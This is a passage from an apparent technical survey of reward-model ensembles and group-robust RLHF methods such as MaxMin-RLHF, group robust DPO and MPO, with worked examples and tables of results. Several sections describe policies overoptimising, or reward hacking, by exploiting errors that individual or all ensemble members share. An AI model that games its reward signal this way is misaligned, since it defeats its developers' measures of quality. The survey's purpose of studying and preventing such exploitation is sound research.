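| 1 | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, 2.0, −1.0 | 1.40 | 0.68 | 0.43 | −0.84 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

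The mean selects response 2 because its four high scores outweigh one very low score. The two mild rules select response 3, and the two harsh ones select response 1. The right choice depends on whether the fifth model's low score reflects a real problem with response 2 or an error, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

At high weights, the variance-weighted rule can give unrealistically low scores. With w = 5 (τ = 0.1), response 2 scores −5.8, although no member scores it below −1. Hahami and colleagues warn of this but still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, arguing that a handful of scores gives little information about the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate is imprecise. With five members and normal errors, its standard error is about 71% of the true variance.

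### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues tested the mean, the minimum and the variance-weighted rule on ensembles of five reward models. Their true reward was a model with 7 billion parameters, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. Most of the ensemble members had 44 million parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. They ran their main comparisons with clean labels and with 25% of the labels reversed. Their tests of different KL penalties and ensemble sizes used the noisy labels.

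The first tests used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. The true reward of the chosen responses was up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. All three rules, including the plain mean, achieved gains of this size, so most of the benefit came from having five models rather than from how Coste and colleagues combined them.

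If five ensemble members have independent normal errors with the same standard deviation s on every response, the error of their mean score has standard deviation 0.45s. Their lowest score falls below the truth by the same average amount for every response, which doesn't affect the ranking, but its error has standard deviation 0.67s, so it is a noisier way to rank responses. The lowest score can do better than the mean only when the members disagree more about some responses than others and tend to overrate those responses.

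In the noisy-label runs, the true reward eventually declined under the mean as the number of sampled responses grew, but not under the minimum or the variance-weighted rule.

PPO was a harder test. Without a KL penalty, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't eliminate it. Adding a penalty with weight 0.01 prevented it, with no noticeable loss of true reward. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, twenty times larger, and lost a good deal of performance. An ensemble can therefore replace much of the KL penalty but not all of it, probably because PPO can reach responses that π0 would almost never give and on which all five members are wrong. (In their main PPO comparison, Coste and colleagues gave each method the penalty weight that worked best for it, which a developer without access to the true reward could not do.)

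With noisy labels, the variance among the ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained on the variance-weighted rule. Rising variance is thus a useful warning that a policy has begun to exploit individual members.

### Errors that every member shares

Stable disagreement between the reward models is much less reassuring, because the models can have the same errors. Coste and colleagues' five models, for example, differed only in the initial values of the output layer and the order of the training examples.

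Eisenstein and colleagues found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles often reduced overoptimisation, according to a summary by Afrin and Shihab in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026). Ensembles worked better when their members already differed before reward-model training than when they differed only in that training. However, policies could still exploit some qualitative failures that all the members shared. Hahami and colleagues add, from the same study, that the minimum can do worse than the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are highly correlated.

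Afrin and Shihab explain the problem by splitting each member's error into a part c that all members share and a part u_k of its own. If these parts are independent, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/K,

expected disagreement = Var(u) × (K − 1)/K.

Disagreement between ensemble members does not depend on their shared error c, and nothing else in the scores can reveal it. If we add any amount h(x,y) to the true reward of each response and subtract it from every member's error, the scores stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from the scores whether the members are all right or all wrong by the same amount.

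Neither the minimum nor the softer rules protect against an error that adds the same amount c to every score of a response. Such an error raises the mean, the minimum and the soft minimum by c, and leaves the variance unchanged.

The table shows the results of these formulas for five members whose errors are normal with a standard deviation of 1. "Effective members" is the number of independent members whose mean would be as accurate as the mean of the K members. It equals K/(1 + (K − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two members' errors. Afrin and Shihab prove that in best-of-n selection with the mean score, the chosen response's score exceeds its true reward by at most √(2v log n) on average, where v is the variance of the mean score's error. The last column gives this bound for n = 12,500.

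| Correlation ρ | Expected disagreement | Effective members | Error of the mean (s.d.) | Error of the minimum (s.d.) | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5.0 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 1.2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 4.0 |

The ensemble at the bottom is barely better than one model, although it looks the most trustworthy because its members rarely disagree. Adding more members of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number of members can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 1.25 here.

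Measuring the shared error requires outside evidence of quality, such as human labels or an exact check of the answer. Many developers would use a stronger judge model instead. Afrin and Shihab show that if the judge makes independent errors, they look exactly like an error that all the members share, so the audit overestimates the shared error. To correct for this, the developer can use two judges whose errors are unrelated, estimate every member's errors against each judge, and take the covariance between the two sets of estimates. The judges' own errors average out in this covariance.

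### Pessimism built into training

Two recent methods avoid scoring responses with an ensemble during policy training. The first, the DPO ensemble of Barla and colleagues, takes the lowest probability that any member gives each response. Each member trains on its own share of the data. Given the same choices, the DPO loss infers a smaller reward gap from a comparison that appears only a few times than from one that appears often.

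Nobody can compute the resulting probabilities for every possible response, so Barla and colleagues use rejection sampling. They draw a response from one member and accept it with probability equal to the lowest probability any member gives it, divided by the probability the drawing member gives it. The average number of draws per accepted response is 1 divided by the sum, over all responses, of the lowest probabilities. In the running example, where one member would almost always answer A and the other B, the sum is 0.0026 and each accepted answer takes about 390 draws. Barla and colleagues suggest a safeguard in which a model could reply "I don't know" if it produces no accepted answer within a set number of draws.

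Their guarantee covers a finite set of prompts and responses. With high probability, the trained policy's true objective falls short of that of any other policy π* by at most roughly

√( C* e^R |X| |Y|² / N ),

where N is the number of comparisons, |X| and |Y| are the numbers of prompts and responses, and rewards lie between 0 and R. The important quantity is C*, which measures how well the data cover the responses that π* gives. If π* always gives a response that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10, and if that response makes up 1% of the data, C* is 100. Ordinary DPO has a similar guarantee, but with the largest such coefficient over all policies, so one response that the data almost never contain can ruin it. This is the formal sense in which the method avoids overoptimisation: a policy that relies on poorly covered responses may be missed, but it can't drag the result down.

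The guarantee is of little use for estimating the error in a real language model, because |Y| is extremely large. It also assumes more members than anyone would train. Even with a single prompt and two responses, the theorem requires 16 members for 95% confidence, and the number grows with the logarithm of |X||Y|². In the experiments, the win rate fell in later epochs under DPO, but two or three members were enough to prevent this. More members made two of the models worse because each member had less data. Barla and colleagues also conclude from their theory that the best ensemble is the smallest one that is reliably pessimistic.

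At its best epoch, their method beat the initial model on 76.1% of AlpacaEval 2 prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The better of two earlier pessimistic methods reached 70.7% and 82.8%. These results come from the faster, token-by-token version, which the theorem does not cover.

The second method changes the reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start from a reward model that already fits the preference data and fine-tune it against an opponent that tries to exploit it. In each step:

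1. The opponent draws n responses to a prompt from a fixed model and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest.
2. An update lowers that response's score relative to the score of a response from a reference policy.
3. The same update also penalises the reward model for predicting the recorded preferences badly, which stops it from becoming too pessimistic.

Best-of-n selection makes the opponent easy to compute. By definition, picking the highest-scoring of n responses gives the highest expected score of any selection rule, so there is no need to train a second network against the first.

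On a dataset of Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with the original reward model beat the human-written summary 32.0% of the time. Fine-tuning the reward model raised this to 39.2%. Xu and colleagues then ran PPO on the pessimistic reward without a KL penalty. They report that the policy moved far from the data yet generally performed as well as or better than DPO and two pessimistic variants of DPO.

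Their adversary chooses one reward function for all prompts, and the objective compares averages, as in the group objective, so the minimum is not strictly per response. How close it comes to a per-response minimum depends on how flexible the reward model is. The preference data constrain scores only for responses like those in the dataset, so a very flexible model could lower the score of each unfamiliar response separately, while a less flexible one has to lower the scores of related responses together.

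### Choosing among sampled answers

A developer can also apply the minimum without training, by sampling several responses and keeping the one whose lowest score is highest. In the running example, this returns C whenever at least one sample is C, which happens 80% of the time with four samples and 99.8% with sixteen.

Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose a robust version of this kind of selection, with reward models for criteria such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness. Their abstract describes a "robust group alignment objective", where the "group" is the set of reward models and the objective is to maximise the worst reward among them. This wording could mean maximising either the lowest average reward or the average of the lowest rewards. The two are the same when a decoder must return one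 candidate for one prompt, because there is nothing to average over. In both cases, the decoder chooses the candidate whose lowest score is highest.

Son and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Yoon's, call this same selection rule WorstCase and use it as a baseline for their own method. Their method computes worst-case weights for the prompt, then picks the candidate with the highest weighted score. The two rules can disagree, as they do when there is one candidate each of A, B and C. The weights are then equal, so A and B score 0.5 and C scores 0.4. Son and colleagues' method picks A or B, while WorstCase picks C.

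Son and colleagues' evaluation, however, is closer to the per-response objective. It counts a win when the lowest reward of the new response exceeds the lowest reward of a response from the reference model. The exact group policy in the running example would win 10% of comparisons and lose 28% by this measure, even though it is optimal for the per-prompt objective. In their test on helpfulness and harmlessness, with GPT-4o as the judge, their method won 59.1% of the time and a rule with equal weights won 57.6%. The small gap may be due as much to a mismatch between the objective and the measure as to any weakness of the method.

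*DARC* (2026) selects candidates by a soft minimum. It also limits the gap between the mean and the soft minimum, which it treats as a measure of disagreement. In the five-member example with τ = 1, that gap is 0.97 for response 2 and 0.04 for response 3, so a limit of 0.5 would exclude response 2 however high its mean. The developer can change the limit without retraining.

### Failures and their signs

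When the reward functions belong to groups with opposed wishes, the most common failure is a bland compromise. The training curve won't show this because the lowest score keeps rising, so developers should also plot the average reward under each reward function. In the running example, both groups' average rewards fall from 0.47 to 0.40 even as the average lowest score rises. If every group's average falls while the objective improves, the compromise is leaving every group worse off.

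One badly scaled member can determine the lowest reward for every response. Suppose the fifth model in the five-member example scores every response 2 points too low. Its scores become −1.0, −3.0 and −1.2, which are the lowest for all three responses, so the other four models have no influence. The mean would drop by only 0.4 for every response, and the ranking would not change.

A developer can detect this by counting how often each member gives the lowest score. Five similar members should each do so about 20% of the time. With one response to each of 1,000 prompts, the standard error of that share is 1.3 percentage points, so a share of 30% is clear evidence of a problem. A member with the right average but far too wide a spread will be lowest on nearly half of the responses. The developer should also count within each prompt, using several responses, because a member that scores too low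 on some prompts and too high on others can have a normal share overall.

If the reward models in an ensemble make correlated errors, their disagreement stays low and the lowest score keeps rising while the responses get worse. The developer can't detect this from the ensemble's own statistics, so they have to schedule a check in advance against human ratings or a reward model from another family.

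### Caution grows with the number of members

Adding members can only lower the minimum. For independent normal errors with standard deviation s, we can work out by how much.

If there are two members with errors a and b, the smaller error is min(a,b) = (a + b)/2 − |a − b|/2. The first term averages zero. The difference a − b is normal with standard deviation s√2, and the average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. The expected minimum is therefore −s/√π, or about −0.56s.

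*K members.* By symmetry, the expected minimum is −s·m_K, where m_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal variables. All K of them lie below z with probability Φ(z)^K, where Φ is the normal distribution function and φ its density. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, so

m_K = ∫ z K Φ(z)^(K−1) φ(z) dz.

This integral generally needs a computer, but there is a simple upper bound. For any t > 0, Jensen's inequality gives exp(t·m_K) ≤ E[exp(t·max)]. The exponential of the maximum is at most the sum of all K exponentials, whose expectation is K exp(t²/2). Taking logarithms gives m_K ≤ (log K)/t + t/2, and choosing t = √(2 log K) makes the right side as small as possible:

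m_K ≤ √(2 log K).

The deduction grows slowly but without limit. The table shows the deduction in units of s, and how much more true reward an unfamiliar response with s = 1 needs to match a familiar one with s = 0.1 on average.

| Members K | Average deduction | Extra reward an unfamiliar response needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56s | 0.51 |
| 5 | 1.16s | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 1.39 |
| 20 | 1.87s | 1.68 |
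| 100 | 2.51s | 2.26 |

A developer who expands an ensemble from five to ten members to get better estimates also makes the objective more pessimistic, perhaps without meaning to. Coste and colleagues found little difference between four and five members and tried no larger ensembles, so their results don't show at what size the added pessimism starts to hurt.

The softer rules don't have this problem. With normal errors, the soft minimum and the variance-weighted rule with w = 1/(2τ) both approach a fixed deduction of s²/(2τ) as members are added. In a large ensemble at τ = 0.5, an unfamiliar response needs 0.99 more true reward than a familiar one, whether there are a hundred members or a thousand. Adding members then improves the estimate, while the level of caution depends only on τ.

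## Training for the worst-off group

Training on the group objective is harder than training on the lowest score of each response, because nobody knows the worst-case weights λ in advance. Training has to find the weights and the policy together:

1. Sort the people who compared responses into groups, using known labels or their choices.
2. Train a reward model for each group and put the models on a common scale.
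3. Sample responses from the current policy π and estimate each group's average reward.
4. Shift weight towards the group with the lowest average.
5. Update the policy on the weighted reward, with the usual KL penalty, and return to step 3.

### Inferring the groups

When people's groups are unknown, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them by expectation-maximisation (EM). EM assigns each person to the reward model that gives that person's choices the highest joint probability. It then retrains each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until they converge.

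EM requires several choices from each person and a record of which choices came from the same person. Suppose one model gives every choice a person made a probability of 0.7 and the other gives every choice 0.5. One comparison favours the first model by only 1.4 to 1, but ten comparisons favour it by 29 to 1.

In a test with 60 simulated users from two groups, EM had assigned every user to the correct group after four rounds. GPT-4 played the users by following written descriptions of their preferences, so each group was probably more uniform than a group of real people.

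The developer also has to choose the number of groups. If the number is too small, EM merges a minority into a larger group. The minority then has no reward function of its own, so the objective no longer protects it.

### Switching and multiplicative weights

MaxMin-RLHF, the method of Chakraborty and colleagues, has the simplest rule for step 4. It puts all the weight on the worst-off group for the next PPO update. The multiplicative weights rule moves more gradually. If a_k is the average reward of group k and η is a step size, the rule is

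λ_k ← λ_k exp(−η a_k) / Σ_j λ_j exp(−η a_j).

If the weights start equal, each weight remains proportional to exp(−η × the sum of the group's past averages). The rule therefore uses all past averages, whereas switching uses only the latest ones.

The earlier example has one prompt and two responses, A and B, equally likely under π0, with r_1 = (1, 0), r_2 = (0, 0.5) and β = 0.1. The worst-case weights are 0.29 and 0.71, and at those weights both groups get an average reward of 0.33. In this run, the weights start equal, η = 0.5, and the policy reaches its exact optimum for the current weights before each weight update.

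With equal weights, the groups average 0.92 and 0.04. The first update multiplies their weights by exp(−0.46) = 0.63 and exp(−0.02) = 0.98, and rescaling gives new weights of 0.39 and 0.61. The table shows all three updates.

| Stage | Weight on r_1 | Weight on r_2 | Average of r_1 | Average of r_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| After update 1 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
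| After update 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| After update 3 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Exact solution | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The step size η matters a great deal. With η = 5, the probability of A would go from 92% to 1%, then 4%, then 96%.

Switching does even worse if the policy trains to its optimum before each switch. The second group is worst off at the start, so the policy trains on r_2 alone and answers A less than 1% of the time. The first group is then worst off, so the policy trains on r_1 alone and answers A almost always. The policy keeps alternating in this way, and after each round one of the groups gets almost no reward.

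Real PPO updates are much smaller, so the policy stays near the balance point instead. The share of updates spent on each group then approaches its worst-case weight, about 29% for r_1. This happens because the policy stops drifting only when the pushes from the two rewards and the KL penalty cancel on average, and the worst-case weights satisfy the same condition. Switching therefore works, but it is stable only when policy updates are small.

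Ramesh and colleagues use multiplicative weights in group robust DPO, which has no separate reward models and works with each group's DPO loss. Let N be the total number of comparisons and N_k the number from group k. Each step draws one comparison at random from the pooled data, then:

- multiplies the weight of its group by exp(η × loss × N/N_k) and rescales all the weights;
- updates the policy on that comparison's loss, multiplied by λ_k N/N_k.

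The factor N/N_k compensates for how rarely a small group's comparisons appear. It is 5 for a group with 20% of the data and 100 for a group with 1%, so a very small group's updates are rare but very large.

Ramesh and colleagues prove that averaging the parameters over T training steps gives a worst-group loss within order 1/√T of the best possible. The proof assumes the loss is convex, which it is, for example, when training changes only the last layer. The bound also grows with the square root of N/N_k, the total number of examples divided by the number in the smallest group, so a 1% minority needs 20 times as many steps as a 20% minority for the same guarantee.

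(Their printed algorithm defines the loss as log σ, without the minus sign. Code that copied it would shift weight towards the groups whose choices the model already predicts best.)

They call the general method group robust preference optimisation (GRPO). GRPO also stands for group relative policy optimisation, the unrelated reinforcement-learning algorithm described earlier. Son and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, use GRPO for the reinforcement-learning algorithm but expand it as "Group Relative Preference Optimization", so even the full name can mislead. If the formula takes a maximum over groups of people or prompts, it describes the robust method.

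### Highest loss and lowest reward

Group robust DPO minimises the highest group loss, which differs from raising the lowest group reward. A group's loss measures how well the policy's implicit reward predicts the group's choices, whereas the group's reward measures how much the group likes the policy's responses.

A group can have both a low loss and a low reward. Suppose a prompt has two responses, and π0 produces the one a group prefers only 0.1% of the time. If the reward gap is 4, the group picks that response in 98% of comparisons. At β = 1, an exact DPO fit predicts these choices as well as any model could, with a loss of 0.09. But it multiplies the odds of the preferred response by only e⁴, or about 55, so the policy still produces that response just 5% of the time.

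A group can also have a high loss that no policy could reduce. If people pick one response with probability q, the lowest possible expected DPO loss is

−q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q).

The lowest possible loss is 0.69 for a group that splits 50/50 on every pair and 0.33 for one that splits 90/10. An untrained policy has an implicit reward of zero for every response, so its loss is 0.69 for both groups. The first group's loss can't fall any further, so the untrained policy is already optimal for the worst-loss objective. Learning the second group's clear preferences doesn't improve that objective.

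Multiplicative weights make this worse during training. Once both groups reach their loss floors, their losses differ by 0.37. With η = 1 and equal starting weights, ten updates at that difference put 97.5% of the weight on the group that splits evenly. A policy with enough capacity and training time can still fit both groups, but otherwise most of the training goes to the noisier group without benefiting it.

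Ramesh and colleagues also apply their method to identity preference optimisation (IPO). If h is the difference between the winner's and the loser's log-ratio of new to old probability, IPO replaces the DPO loss with

(h − 1/(2β))².

DPO can push h towards infinity when each pair has only one recorded label, while IPO has a finite target. IPO's squared loss also has a floor, q(1 − q)/β², so groups with noisier labels get more weight, as they do under DPO.

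In two of their synthetic tests, group robust IPO had a lower worst-group validation loss than ordinary IPO but a higher worst-group reward error, which is the shortfall in true reward when the model picks the action it rates best. They attribute this mismatch to overfitting. Group robust DPO had the lowest reward error in both tests.

A developer who uses the loss can subtract from each group's loss the loss of a model trained on that group alone. This removes most of the floor and turns the objective into a form of regret. A developer who wants to raise the lowest reward should measure it directly on sampled responses. (As shown earlier, Ramesh and colleagues' Proposition 2 does not make the two objectives equivalent.)

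### The minimum of batch averages

As noted earlier, the lowest average in a small batch tends to fall below the lowest true average. To see how the gap closes as batches grow, let M_n be the expected value of the lowest average when a batch has n responses:

M_n = E[ min_k (1/n) Σ_i r_k(x_i,y_i) ].

M_1 is the per-response value. As n grows, M_n never decreases, and it approaches the group value because each sample average approaches its true average by the law of large numbers.

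*Proof.* Leaving out each response in turn from a batch of n + 1 gives n + 1 smaller batches of n responses. Under each reward function, the average of the full batch equals the mean of the smaller batches' averages. The minimum of a mean is at least the mean of the minimums, so the lowest average of the full batch is at least the mean of the smaller batches' lowest averages. Taking expectations gives M_(n+1) ≥ M_n.

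When two groups have equal true averages, the shortfall in M_n is about 0.4s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of r_1 − r_2 over the policy's responses. Quadrupling the batch therefore halves the shortfall.

The bias also affects which policy training favours. For the running example with responses A, B and C, the table gives M_n for the group policy, before subtracting the KL penalty, and then the probability of C under the policy that maximises M_n minus the penalty.

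| Batch size | Expected lowest batch average under the group policy | Probability of C under the policy that maximises M_n less the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 64 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Unlimited | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Computing the minimum on a batch of two trains almost the same policy as using the worst-case reward per response. Splitting a large batch across several processors can cause the same problem if each processor takes its own minimum.

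The remedy is a running average for each group,

a_k ← (1 − c) a_k + c × (the group's average in the new batch),

with a small c such as 0.05. If the policy changes slowly, this is as precise as a single batch of n(2 − c)/c responses, or 624 when n is 16. The cost is a delay, because the estimate mostly reflects the last 20 or so batches.

It also helps to set the weights from earlier batches, then train on a new one. The choice of reward function then can't depend on the responses it scores, so a noisy choice no longer penalises responses on which the groups disagree. Multiplicative weights have much the same effect without a separate running average, provided η is small enough that one batch barely changes them.

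### The experiments of 2024

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on film reviews with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In the preference data, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive reviews and 20% favoured short ones. These preferences don't conflict, which made the test easy. Ordinary RLHF on the pooled data produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short.

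A larger test used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu2-7B and three pairs of user groups with different preferences, again simulated by GPT-4. Pooled training already failed in the reward model. On the first pair, with equal numbers of users from groups A and B, the reward model correctly predicted 67% of A's choices and 70% of B's. With ten A users for every B user, it predicted 72% of A's choices but only 42% of the minority's, which is worse than chance.

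Chakraborty and colleagues then trained policies and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers with the original model's on 50 prompts, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives win rates in per cent, with group A's first.

| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | Pooled, 1:1 | Pooled, 2:1 | Pooled, 6:1 | Pooled, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 57.5, 60.0 | 56.0, 52.0 | 57.8, 44.0 | 54.8, 48.0 | 55.1, 45.1 |
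| P2 | 54.5, 56.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.6, 51.7 | 52.1, 49.4 | 54.0, 46.0 |
| P3 | 57.8, 55.6 | 55.9, 52.6 | 55.6, 48.9 | 58.1, 46.7 | 56.0, 45.0 |

When the data are pooled at a 10:1 ratio, the minority prefers the original model to the trained one in all three pairs. MaxMin-RLHF keeps both groups above 54% without clearly hurting group A.

However, the paper describes the data for MaxMin-RLHF as evenly split between the groups, so the fair comparison is with pooled training at 1:1. Compared with that baseline, MaxMin-RLHF raises the lowest win rate by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. All three gains are positive, but each is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate, which is about 7 points with 50 prompts. The table therefore gives stronger evidence for balancing the data than for maximising the minimum reward across groups.

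Ramesh and colleagues tested group robust IPO with Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with 309 to 712 questions per country. Each prompt named the country and listed the answer options. In each comparison, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. This design removes the noise problem, because labels within a country never contradict each other, but it also discards the views of everyone who chose a different answer.

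Over five random seeds, group robust IPO had lower worst-group loss, higher worst-group accuracy and smaller differences between countries than ordinary IPO. The weights moved to the two groups that the model had predicted worst before preference training began. Ramesh and colleagues report these results in charts without giving the numbers. They held out only 10% of the data for testing, which is about 31 questions for China, so accuracy for China has a standard error of around 8 percentage points per run.

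Synthetic tests of the group robust methods also included a simpler alternative, weighting each comparison by the inverse of its group's size. When the groups differed only in size, this did nearly as well as the robust methods, and in one setting it matched group robust IPO exactly. It fell behind when one group was also harder to learn. It therefore makes sense for a developer to try simple reweighting first and move to adaptive weights if a gap between groups remains.

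### When the worst-off group is also small

The 2024 win rates don't show how MaxMin-RLHF performs when it has little data from the minority. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minority shares from 1% to 20%. The minority's score fell as its share shrank, and with MaxMin-RLHF the two groups came close to parity only when that share was about 20%.

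Maximising the lowest group reward can't protect a group whose reward model is wrong. Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, and the usual bound on its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons. If a minority supplies 1% of the comparisons, its bound is ten times as wide as one based on the whole dataset. Training may then focus on raising the minority's estimated reward while its true reward barely changes.

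Mukherjee and colleagues propose that the groups' reward models share a linear layer, which is trained on everyone's comparisons and extracts a few common features. Each group has its own small set of weights on those features. The policy still trains on the reward of the worst-off group.

They compared this with MaxMin-RLHF on two tasks. In the film-review task, the majority wants short reviews, and the minority's reward gives 30% weight to brevity and 70% to positive sentiment. In the other, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solves school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The majority mostly values brevity, the minority mostly values guiding questions, and both give 20% weight to correctness. The table shows the minority's average score. A MaxMin policy trained on the true rewards scores 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics.

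| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, shared layer | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, shared layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | not reported | not reported | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Sharing helps most when the minority is smallest. In mathematics, with a 5% minority, the minority preferred the shared-layer policy to the true-reward policy on 25% of prompts, compared with 5% for MaxMin-RLHF. With minorities of 15% and 20%, MaxMin-RLHF did better on both measures, although the paper's summary says the shared-layer method consistently outperforms it. One would expect this pattern if sharing reduces noise but also pulls the minority's reward towards the majority's.

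The mathematics scores for MaxMin-RLHF also fluctuate, from 0.24 at 1% to 0.14 at 5% and 0.32 at 15%. The reported errors of 0.002 to 0.004 are far too small to explain this, so they probably leave out differences between training runs. In both tasks, the groups share a preference by design, which favours a method for finding shared preferences.

One lemma in the accompanying theory is too strong. It bounds every group's reward error in terms of the size of the whole dataset, so a group with no comparisons would get the same bound, even though the data would contain no information about its weights on the shared features.

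According to another lemma, the worst-off group is the one whose own trained policy has the highest entropy, meaning it spreads probability most evenly over responses. A counterexample has two responses that are equally likely under π0, with β = 0.1, r_1 = (1, 1.1) and r_2 = (0, 1). The second group is worse off under every policy, but the first group's policy has the higher entropy. The paper's estimate of how many comparisons are needed to find the worst-off group depends on this lemma, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the theorems are.

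### Mixing policies that are already trained

Running reinforcement learning on a changing reward is expensive. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, avoid it by training one policy π_k for each reward function, for example with DPO, and then combining them:

π(y|x) ∝ Π_k π_k(y|x)^(λ_k).

As in the running example, a weighted geometric mean of single-reward policies has the same form as the group policy. Only the weights remain to be found, and they minimise the average over prompts of

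log Σ_y Π_k π_k(y|x)^(λ_k).

The method, called mixing preference optimisation, samples a prompt and several responses from π0, estimates the gradient of this expression and updates λ multiplicatively. The logarithm of a sample average is too low on average, so a small number of responses per prompt leaves an error that more steps don't remove. It is the counterpart of the batch-size effect above. Wang and colleagues show that the error in the objective shrinks in proportion to one over the number of responses. (Their printed algorithm leaves out a division by π0 that their formula for the objective includes, and the samples come from π0, so code should follow the formula.)

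The weights give a mixture that minimises the largest regret across the groups, whereas MaxMin-RLHF maximises the lowest average reward. The objectives differ slightly because, with trained policies, each reward is measured relative to its best attainable value, as explained earlier.

The experiments used Qwen 2.5-7B with three objectives, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as judges. One baseline, Reward Soups, combines the three single-objective models with equal weights. The table gives percentage win rates against the reference model.

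| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Mixed policies | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 | 51.2 |
| 0.1 | Reward Soups | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 | 53.5 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 | 50.7 |
| 0.5 | Mixed policies | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 | 55.0 |
| 0.5 | Reward Soups | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 51.9 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 | 51.6 |

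Mixing has the highest minimum at both settings, but its lead is clear only at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, all three methods produce models that are less helpful than the one they started from. MaxMin-RLHF used three ready-made reward models, while the mixed policies were trained on preference data, so the difference in their results could come from the rewards as much as from the method.

At β = 0.1, the humorous policy's learned weight was close to zero because the harmless policy already scored well on humour. A low weight therefore doesn't mean that the developer is neglecting an objective.

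This approach reduces compute during training but not during generation, when every policy has to stay in memory. A new objective requires another policy and new weights. Normalising the product one token at a time makes sampling take less compute, but it gives a different distribution from the formula, which normalises over whole responses.

### Recomputing the weights during generation

Son and colleagues call their method for steering a model block by block robust multi-objective decoding. Before generating any text for users, the developer trains a value function for each reward, which predicts the final reward from a partial response. For every stretch of text, the method then:

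1. samples several candidate blocks, often 16 of them, from the reference model;
2. predicts the final reward of each candidate under every reward function;
3. starts from equal weights and updates them multiplicatively towards the worst case;
4. keeps the candidate with the highest weighted prediction and moves on to the next block.

The weights depend on the prompt and the text so far, so a user who asks a risky question gets different weights from one who asks for a long explanation. Weighting this way gives the per-prompt objective, or a stricter version of it when blocks are short.

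Son and colleagues tested the method with Gemma 2 2B, counting a win when its response had a higher lowest reward than the reference model's response. It won more than 70% of the time on a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset and more than 57% of the time on UltraFeedback, which has five objectives. Equal weights did worse in both tests. On the first dataset, equal weights improved helpfulness much more than harmlessness, and the robust weights partly corrected this imbalance.

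Block length affects how far the method can move from the reference model. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the win rate fell as blocks grew from 16 to 256 tokens, because the method chooses less often when blocks are longer. On UltraFeedback, the win rate was highest at 16 and 32 tokens and lowest at 4, perhaps because the value functions can't distinguish between such short blocks.

In a third test, Son and colleagues used up to ten values, such as autonomy and justice, as objectives. The lowest reward fell as they added objectives, but the lead over equal weights stayed about the same. When they added the values in reverse order, the lowest reward was already much lower with two objectives, which suggests that one hard-to-satisfy value caused much of the drop.

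To calculate the weights, the method samples candidates from the reference model and then multiplies each one's contribution by its probability under that model, which counts the probability twice. Over a block of 16 tokens, these probabilities can differ by many orders of magnitude, so a single candidate can dominate the estimate. An unweighted average over the samples would match the intended formula. Generation is also slower, because with 16 candidates the model generates 16 tokens for every one it keeps.

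### Instability and lost average performance

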